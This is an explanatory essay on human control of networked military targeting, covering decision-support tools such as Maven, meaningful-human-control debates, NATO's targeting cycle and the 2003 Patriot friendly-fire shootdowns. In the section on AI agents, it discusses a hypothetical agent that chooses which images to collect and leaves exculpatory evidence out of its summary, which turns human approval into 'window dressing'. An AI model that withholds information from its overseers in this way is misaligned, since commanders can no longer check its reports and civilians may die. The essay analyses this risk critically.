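# Human Control of Networked Military Targeting

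## What is a networked targeting system, and what counts as human control of it?

A networked targeting system, also commonly called a sensor-to-shooter network, connects sensors, data links, software, people and weapons so that one part can attack what another detects. Each part, human or machine, that receives, changes or passes on information is a node. For example, a radar operator, the program that draws the radar's contacts on a map and the general who approves the strike are all nodes.

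Armed forces have long split the work of targeting among many people. Over the past three decades they have handed more of it to software and connected equipment that used to work separately, so an attack may now depend on many small judgements made in different places, some of them months earlier. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have meanwhile argued about how much control a human must keep over a weapon, but most of them had one weapon and one operator in mind.

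### The parts, in the order information reaches them

Hew (2017), in *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter*, a report for Australia's defence science agency, reduces the path to four activities: measure, track, decide and act. All four run at once, as when a rifleman keeps scanning while thinking about what to do. Hew also gives a template for the information passed between them. A measurement records the reading a place gave at a certain time. A track is the network's running record of one object, stating that the object has, or will have, a certain property over a certain interval. An action specifies who will do what to which object. Tracks are inferred from measurements, so anyone who receives only the track doesn't have the readings it was based on.

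Real networks have more stations than that. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, uses the example of a British force facing a Russian army. One of the targets, a headquarters detected through its satellite radio, illustrates the route through the network.

The *sensor* here is a direction finder, a receiver that picks up a transmission and estimates where it came from. Radars, cameras on drones and satellites, phone intercepts and soldiers with binoculars are sensors too. A *data link* carries the report onward, and its speed limits what it can carry. In Hew's example, an artillery observer can correct the guns' aim in a few spoken words, but a map of moving dots needs the position of every object sent repeatedly, and video needs every pixel. A slow link is therefore enough for people to send each other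 conclusions, but not the evidence behind them.

In the next step, *fusion*, software and analysts compare reports from several sensors, judge which ones concern the same object, and build the track. *Identification* then assigns the track a presumed identity. A standard tool for aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a coded reply. An aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. Ground targets seldom provide even this much evidence of their identity. Direction finding becomes less accurate with distance, as Tollast and colleagues point out, and the enemy can send false signals. Unless the site is in an empty area, the staff will therefore want a second look from the air or from space before they accept that the transmitter is a headquarters.

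Once they accept it, they enter the headquarters in the *target database*, the list of sites and objects from which planners choose what to strike. Entries can include a target's priority and the preferred way of attacking it. Separate lists name the places where strikes are restricted and those where they are forbidden. Israel's forces "bank" targets this way before a war, in AI-enabled databases that track thousands of them.

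A *recommendation* pairs the target with a weapon. It might be to jam the headquarters if it sits among civilians, or to shell it if it doesn't. *Approval* comes from whoever holds authority over that kind of target, which can mean a minister for a very sensitive one or, in a large war, a junior commander for one that turns up in the field. The *weapon* is then used, and some weapons steer themselves or search for the target in the final stage of the attack. *Damage assessment* is the work of finding out what the strike did, and the results change the database and the next plan. Militaries formally describe this process as the targeting cycle, which runs from a commander's aims through target selection and attack to the assessment of results.

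How long the cycle takes depends on the target. Planners locate a *deliberate* target in advance, often by days or weeks. A *dynamic* target is a target of opportunity that the staff knew about but had not located, or that emerged within a day of the attack. Either kind can also be *time-sensitive*, meaning that the chance to hit it will soon pass, so commanders must move it up the queue or accept more risk. The number of targets matters as much as speed. Tollast and colleagues describe counter-terrorism as involving a planned operation every few weeks and several dynamic strikes a day, whereas a war between large armies could bring hundreds of targets a day.

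### From a chain to a web

In the older arrangement, one radar stays paired with one launcher. Hew calls such arrangements "just-in-case" because the shooter waits, often idle, in case a target appears. In the "just-in-time" alternative, the link forms when a target appears, using whichever sensor and weapon are free. Air forces already did something like this in 2017, but on a 24-hour planning cycle, which works only against slow-moving targets. Hew proposed forming the link within seconds.

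Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka had already set out the idea in 1998, under the name network-centric warfare, in an article that Hew counts among the seminal works. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to bring AI into its daily work, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the same change in the forces of China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, wrote in a memo that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, would become a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Every American regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the memo made AI central to the Pentagon's plans to link sensors with shooters.

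By then the United States and Israel had shown what large target databases and shared software make possible. Some reports say they carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Militaries had long used AI in targeting, but the scale and pace looked new to RUSI.

No military has a web in which any sensor can serve any weapon. Tollast and colleagues call the seamless version "more a guiding vision than an operational reality", and they describe mostly mundane problems. Several staffs want the same drone at once. Headquarters on land, at sea and in the air have to consult one another to avoid wasting scarce missiles or committing fratricide, an attack by a force on its own side or its allies. Britain's project, the Digital Targeting Web, is still so new that the people who will work in it disagree about how much it will change.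 Forces today have common software for handling targets, but many people still work between the sensors and the weapons.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons for a person to approve. People tend to conflate the two in public debate.

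The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words, and the definition is broad enough to cover weapons that armies already own. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that it includes Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars to destroy, Iron Dome, which defends against incoming projectiles, and arguably landmines. Britain's defence ministry reserved the term for machines that understand "higher level intent and direction", which no existing weapon does. A House of Lords committee found the British definition out of step with the rest of the world.

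A system's capabilities don't determine on their own how much control humans have, since an army can choose not to use all of them. Anduril's Altius drone can fly a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

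Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the civilian-harm monitor produced with the AI Now Institute, illustrates decision support by following an invented strike from first signal to aftermath. (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it.) A phone enters an area around a disused community centre where an army logs every visitor. Software intercepts a text message and translates it as "launching soon". It matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, the threshold at which the system classes someone as a member. An analyst who doesn't speak the dialect has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it, and confirms the score. Commanders send a drone, whose software labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males, and the analyst recommends a strike. Critics of these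 systems wrote the story, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it does show how much has already happened before a person is asked to approve anything.

Such arrangements are usually classified by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and may stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, a person switches it on and has no further role. These categories roughly correspond to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. According to a paper the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote for arms talks, ICRC (2019), a supervisor on the loop needs awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working link or physical control for doing so.

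Asking whether a person is "in the loop" treats targeting as a single decision, when it involves several made at different points. The analyst with three minutes was in the loop, but someone else had set the threshold at seven, another person had chosen that building to watch, and a translation program had rendered a text message as a threat. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm would have to hunt them one by one. A person selected the formation, but it is unclear, including under American policy, whether a person selected the lone tank behind a barn.

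The difficulty gets worse when the machines are separate. Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that checks a target a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human in the kill chain. The satellite and drone don't fire, and the gun doesn't select the target, so none of them is an autonomous weapon on its own, but together they do what an autonomous weapon does. For this reason, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses the data and selects the targets as a weapon system in its own right. A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the proposal some urgency by ordering the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

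### Meaningful human control

*Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of UK policy by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", the phrase that has done most to shape the debate. The paper named three requirements for such control. The operator and the planners must have adequate *information* about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects of the attack. A person must start the attack by a positive *action*. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be *accountable* for the consequences.

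A later background paper, Article 36 (2016), added the requirement that the technology be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. It also stated explicitly that people must judge and act while their information is still accurate, and that they may need a way to intervene in a system that runs for long. It argued that, in equally complex surroundings, human control is weaker when a system covers a larger area or runs longer, because people may enter the area and the commander's purpose may change. Since then, the usual elements of human control have been information, time, the power to intervene, and accountability.

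States took to the phrase more readily than to calls for a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this partly to its simplicity and partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which let governments agree on the words before they agreed on what they meant. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that the phrase adds much. She objects that the law of war already requires the information, that requiring a human action removes the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes after the event and so cannot change how the weapon behaves. Her last objection seems hasty, since people who expect to answer for a strike may well take more care. She is more convincing when she says that a test covering only the final operator overlooks the designers who set a system's limits and the planners who chose where to use it.

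The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, explains why. The right amount of human involvement differs between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which defend ships and ground forces, can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could. Automation can also free a person to think about the wider situation. The United States considers control the wrong thing to measure because an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, if he or she just reflexively presses a button to approve what the machine recommends.

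Article 36 uses the same example of a button-presser to argue that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding, does not have control in any substantive sense. Both sides agree on this, so the choice between the words "control" and "judgement" matters less than it might seem. They disagree about whether a person must apply judgement to each attack. Article 36 holds that the law requires it. The American paper defends a deliberate decision to permit weapons that make some targeting "decisions" themselves, and opposes new international standards that technology might soon make outdated. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted the Pentagon's position that, under its directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is doubtful, because by the American government's own earlier account the directive sets a looser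 requirement, judgement at an appropriate level.

It is also unclear what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that speakers soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", leaving it open whether they meant the weapon, its critical functions or the attack. Of these, only the attack involves every part of a network. Article 36 accepted in 2016 that a commander's information may come from a wider system of people and machines, but it insisted that an understanding of the aim, the technology and the surroundings must at some point come together in one informed judgement. A network's design does not guarantee this, because the officer who knows why the headquarters matters, the engineer who knows how the software sorts signals and the analyst who knows the street may be different people who never speak to each other.

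## Who or what decides that a target will be struck?

NATO doctrine assigns all these people roles in a six-phase targeting cycle. American doctrine may count the phases differently, but the steps are essentially the same. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof explains how the cycle works in practice. Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, attended targeting courses and wargames and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, legal advisers and commanders.

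A hypothetical example helps show how the work is divided. NATO planners suspect that a long vehicle, parked half inside a farm shed for a week, is a mobile missile launcher. It is actually a well-drilling rig, whose folded mast looks like a missile tube from above.

### Six phases for one shed

Part of the selection happens before the cycle starts. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member state sits, approves broad target sets, such as air defences or ballistic missiles, and sets limits on the operation. In phase 1 the joint force commander turns these instructions into tasks. Suppose one task is to stop missile attacks on a port. Nobody knows about the shed yet, but the staff no longer have to debate whether a missile launcher is worth attacking and only have to find one.

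The shed becomes a target in phase 2, *target development*. Analysts first study how the parts of the enemy's missile force depend on one another, which can take many months. Software may help with the search. Ekelhof describes an American intelligence project meant to find mobile launchers and alert analysts whenever one goes from a harmless posture to a threatening one. Its developers must first teach the program what "normal" looks like. In the invented case, a similar program labels the vehicle "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.81. Months earlier, an engineer and a staff officer set the threshold for an alert at 0.75, because a lower one had given the analysts too many false alarms. (A score of 0.81 means that 81 in 100 such vehicles are launchers only if the developers matched the scores closely to real results.) An analyst looks at the picture and confirms the label, noting that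 the roof hides the front half of the vehicle.

The staff then *vet* the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the vehicle does for the enemy what they think it does. In this case, they check against the same picture. When they *validate* the target, they ask whether an attack would serve the commander's aims, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and what would happen if they left the target alone. The air component nominates the shed for the joint target list, and a working group reviews it. The case then goes to a board of legal and political advisers, national representatives and the commander, who can approve the target, reject it or suspend it for lack of intelligence. The commander approves it, and the shed goes onto the prioritised list as a launcher, while the note about the roof stays in the analyst's file.

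In phase 3, planners choose the means of attack. The Capability Analysis Tool estimates how effective different weapons would be, and another program, DCiDE, helps estimate collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their property. The planners recommend a satellite-guided bomb. They expect little collateral damage because they have recorded the farmhouse as empty. The commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. This judgment assumes that the target's label is correct, since destroying a drilling rig would bring no military advantage.

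The commander gives final approval in phase 4 and assigns the attack to the air component. In phase 5, the air planners repeat the earlier steps in more detail, and a pilot flies the mission. Debates about autonomous weapons concentrate on phase 5 because it is the only phase in which anyone uses a weapon.

In phase 6, the assessment, a drone confirms that the bomb hit the right coordinates. But from the air, a wrecked drilling rig may look much like a wrecked launcher, and Ekelhof notes that people on the ground may be needed to discover what an air attack did to its surroundings. If nobody checks on the ground, planners will start the next round believing that the enemy has one fewer launcher, even if the bomb hit a drilling rig.

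### The pilot, the commander and the machine

A pilot may have very little to decide. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post, Ekelhof follows an F-16 sent to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. The pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, the collateral damage estimate and the recommended weapons. The pilot then flies within range and presses the release when a computer suggests the moment. The bomb steers by satellite, so nobody on board has to see what it will hit. Because the planners expect little harm to civilians, the pilot may not need to ask for approval in flight. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any point.

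Ekelhof concludes that control over targeting was distributed long before AI was used in it. Several people make critical choices at different moments, some before anyone has considered which weapon to use. By one estimate that Ekelhof cites, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. Ekelhof developed the argument further in a doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019). The argument undermines a common assumption in the debate on autonomous weapons that a crewed aircraft shows what full human control looks like. The F-16 mission is one example in which the pilot cannot see the target, and a pilot supporting troops in daylight may have far more to judge, but Ekelhof presents the mission as routine.

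The opposing view is that all this is preparation. The analyst and the software advise, and the person who authorises the strike makes the decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper says AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. This view matches the way armies are organised. A label on a screen does not lead to a strike until someone with authority acts on it, and an officer who was free to refuse cannot easily say that someone else decided.

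In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode (2025), a professor of international relations in Denmark, finds that American and British military thinkers both see AI as a tool, with the human above it. Bode rejects this view, drawing partly on work with Anna Nadibaidze. Bode instead speaks of *agency*, the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that people and machines share it. On this account, agency arises from the way they work together, so studying either one alone will miss it.

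The analyst in the invented case was free to reject the label, but it is hard to judge a vehicle independently once a box marked "launcher" surrounds it. The label also depended on people who had earlier sorted pictures into launchers and other vehicles. Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum according to how much room they leave for human or machine choices. Ekelhof mostly divides control among the members of an organisation, whereas Bode adds that working with a machine changes how its users judge. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. Bode's spectrum has no units, and two observers could place the same analyst at different points on it.

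A fairer test of these accounts is to ask who could have changed the outcome, and what each of them knew.

| Who | How they could have prevented the strike | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer and staff officer | By setting the threshold above 0.81 | That some false labels would pass, but nothing about this shed |
| Analyst | By rejecting the label or asking for another picture | That the roof hid half the vehicle |
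| Collateral-damage planners | By recording people in the farmhouse, which might have stopped the attack | What the file contained about nearby buildings |
| Commander | By refusing or suspending approval | That approval would lead to an attack, but nothing about the roof |
| Pilot | By not releasing the bomb | The description, the coordinates and the weather |

The program could also have changed the outcome, since a lower score would have raised no alert, but it had no information about bombs or farms. The ability to change the outcome isn't enough to make someone a decider, since the mechanic who fuelled the aircraft had it too. A decider needs both power and knowledge, and in this case nobody had enough of both. The commander had the clearest power to stop the attack and knew what approval would do. The analyst had the one fact that counted against the attack, but may have assumed that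 someone would check again.

Cooper's view is therefore right about permission, since the commander decided to attack and could have declined. But other people and a program had classified the vehicle as a launcher before the commander approved the attack. Calling their work "advice" understates it, because a person can weigh advice only against other information. If the analyst's note had reached the board with the label, the commander could have chosen whether to believe the label. How much an approver decides depends on the information the network delivers, regardless of the approver's rank.

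### Links made at the last moment

Hew points out that one well-equipped person can carry out every step from measurement to action, while in larger systems each person or machine performs only some of them. It therefore helps to know whose work one is relying on. For targets that appeared suddenly, forces in 2017 still relied on "just-in-case" links, set up beforehand, rather than the "just-in-time" links Hew proposed.

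Hew was interested in efficiency, but the timing of the link also affects what people can know about each other. A missile crew that always works with the same radar learns its faults, and the radar crew know that someone may shoot based on what they report.

Suppose a drone crew are counting lorries on a road when software passes their picture of the shed to an artillery unit. The crew may have identified the vehicle only as carefully as a traffic count requires. The gunners receive a position and a type of target. They could ask where the information came from, but the arrangement exists to save the time that asking would take. A good log would let investigators reconstruct the link later, but it would not help the gunners when they fire.

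People already know less about a strike when it is planned late. Ekelhof reports that pilots on dynamic missions get only the information they need to attack effectively, and may not know what kind of target they are attacking or why. Planning ahead leaves time for someone to ask, though it doesn't guarantee that pilots will know more, as the F-16 pilot's case shows. The American cycle for planning air attacks still needs 72 hours of lead time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten it greatly.

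### The Maven Smart System

Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, is the main real example of a network that combines these fragments. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how it works from public demonstrations, company documents and a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Maven can put drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models search the video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each.

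When a user selects one of the boxes, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available to attack the target. The user can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs, then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, and help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions and propose what to do next.

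Analysts review the labels, a user chooses the target and the weapon, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers also noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. Probasco adds that Maven can restrict data and adapt its display according to each user's role and security clearance. That protects secrets, but an approver may not see everything the analyst saw.

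Maven solves a real problem. Ekelhof reports that by 2018 analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of drone video, and that NATO members had repeatedly run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting a campaign. Staff also spent much of their time moving information between systems. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Its users grew from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates is ten times what they could have managed before Maven.

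The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, Probasco writes, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, and military experts widely regard it as the most efficient in American history. (CSIS dates the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco to 2022.)

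This comparison measures how many people it takes to reach a given output, not how often either cell chose the wrong target. The corps was also working in exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 staff were fighting a war. And the two counts may not cover the same kinds of work. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in Scarlet Dragon, and their engineers aren't included in the 20. When they built the models, before the exercise began, engineers made some of the judgements that staff officers had made in 2003. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement, but its figures concern speed and staffing.

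Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack it. If 20 people split those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve them all would have less than four seconds for each.

### AI agents

The Pentagon wants to automate more of the steps in between. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the defense department now calls itself. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents to manage battles and support decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent here is a language model that has memory and access to other software, and can plan and carry out a task without a person specifying each step. Hegseth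 wanted users to demonstrate each project within six months. A tool in development by June would use agents to offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026).

The strategy puts speed first. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. The memo tells officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. It also requires the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Analysts who have learned when to distrust one model could therefore be working with another before they know its weaknesses.

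Hegseth also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models had provided Maven's language abilities, refused to accept this wording or drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, CSIS reports. A supplier's terms of use are another place where people may decide, long before an attack, what software will do in it.

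In the invented case, an agent could affect the outcome before the vehicle is labelled. The program that found the drilling rig only searched the pictures it received, but an agent could also choose which pictures to collect. It might send the drone to another site before anyone saw the front of the vehicle, or omit a farmer's phone call about a broken drill from its summary. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this makes the human's final approval "window dressing". Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but withholds the alibi. The prosecutor files the charges in good faith, but the officer has determined the result.

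Davidovic overstates how much agents differ from older software by saying that people decide beforehand what the older software should flag. A computer-vision model can mistake a drilling rig for a launcher without anyone having written a rule that makes it do so, and Ekelhof had already warned in 2018 about technology that selects which data its operators see. The comparison with the police officer is still useful, but it is less hopeless than Davidovic suggests, because a prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file. A commander could do the same if the software recorded what the agent left out and the attack left time for someone to read the record.

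## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

The drilling rig example was invented, but real crews have also fired in good faith because a machine mislabelled the target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch the screens. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

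In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it can mistake many more objects for missiles.

Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

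### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado, which had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet, appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired.

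Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin (2004) was presenting the results of the RAF's board of inquiry). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings. These are the contributions that bore most directly on the crew's decision:

| Contribution | What had gone wrong | What the board concluded |
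|---|---|---|
| Classification | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them | The criteria should have been much narrower and based on Iraq's weapons |
| IFF | The Tornado's transponder had a fault | A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented both the classification and the shot |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States | A fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friend |
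| Firing rules | The crew could fire in self-defence at a track with this classification | The rules were too weak to stop a misclassification from leading to a shot |
| Doctrine and training | The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms | If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed |

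The crew's check was weaker than it looked because it reused evidence behind the computer's label. Patriot's computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew then took the same missing reply as confirmation. This is a common-source error, in which one mistake makes several checks fail because they all rely on the same data or assumption.

Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but the battery hadn't loaded them, perhaps because its communications were poor. The board counted this against the battery. Loading the codes would have helped only if the fault had left the Tornado's transponder able to send them, and the board thought the fault was most likely a power failure. The crew had checked their switches and didn't know anything was wrong, because the cockpit didn't warn of certain power failures, so they had no reason to use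 the procedures for returning without IFF.

The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which means that it had no direct links to its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. The crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), examines why commanders let the shootdowns happen. It uses a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineering professor, that treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation. At each level of command, the analyst asks what should have kept the aircraft safe, what people there knew, and why their decisions made sense to them.

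McCarthy finds that the battery could identify aircraft only by encrypted IFF query. The battalion knew this but let it operate because troops nearby needed protection from missiles. The battalion could have told the crew by radio to narrow the computer's criteria, but didn't. The air command had also set the height and speed for approaches to the base without allowing for the Patriots nearby, even though the land and air headquarters had exchanged liaison officers. McCarthy relied mainly on the published summaries, so some of the motives in the thesis are guesses. Its most useful point is that the battalion could have dealt with the danger before the Tornado appeared on the screen, and that the radio relay was probably too slow to help after that.

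The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when it was classified as a missile. With a minute, the crew might have been able to wait for the Tornado's path to change. The longer figure seems better supported, since the board had witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

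### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as AP reported from a Central Command briefing. (Central Command runs American operations in the Middle East.)

This time the pilot mistook a friend for an enemy. The Defense Science Board's summary reports only that the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system. It doesn't describe the cockpit display, the checks available to the pilot or the time for a decision. The incident does show that a battery's mistakes could endanger its own crew, since a pilot threatened by a radar also has a right of self-defence.

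### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary of the shootdown. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also detected what it took to be a missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command post ordered a launch, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

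Unnamed sources told Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war, that the screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery's own position (Riggs, *Blue On Blue*, 2004). They said the symbol also indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. This fits the official account of how the reports reinforced one another.

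Agreement between two radars is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Army also found that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery, according to *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over White's death. If the same interference reached both batteries, the second report repeated the error and gave no independent support. Central Command's summary didn't explain why the operators were fooled, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

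Accounts differ on whether the crew was shooting at White's jet. In the official account, they mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley believes that there was no real object behind the track, and that the Patriot missile's seeker found the F/A-18 when the interceptor reached the place where the ballistic missile should have been.

The accounts also differ on how the launch happened. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. But the batteries remained in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. Hawley says that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* instead quotes a 2019 study by the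 Center for Naval Analyses, which found that an operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". Both may describe the same act, since readying the launchers amounted to approval. But confusion about the mode and failure to check the target would need separate fixes.

Operators could check the track's flight data in one tab on the console, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources say the missiles had launched before anyone looked. A Navy command criticised the tactical director for skipping this check against standing instructions, in a letter that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, cited in the lawsuit. The command also noted that operators could have ordered the missiles to destroy themselves at any point before impact. An AWACS radar surveillance aircraft was correctly tracking the F/A-18 as friendly, but the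 military hadn't integrated Patriot with it. Raytheon had an interest in stressing the Army's mistakes, and the judge listed these points without ruling on them.

The official summary and Riggs both describe the time available as seconds, without giving an exact figure. According to Riggs's sources, the crew of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18 turn into a missile symbol. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the supposed threat and had more time, so they waited, examined the flight data and held fire.

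### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

In thirty days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board called this "a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio", though the figures give about 4,600 to 1. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six more missiles that Patriot did not engage because of where they were heading. Including them lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1. With some 60 batteries operating, friendly aircraft may have come into a Patriot radar's view millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

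The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis system couldn't reliably share and match their tracks, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". Finally, the Army had set Patriot up for heavy missile attacks, with largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust the software, even though most aircraft in the sky were friendly.

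Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory gives a much more alarming number, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. American Patriot units made eleven engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Because the rate counts only engagements, it leaves out the F-16, at which Patriot didn't fire, and every false track on which a crew held fire.

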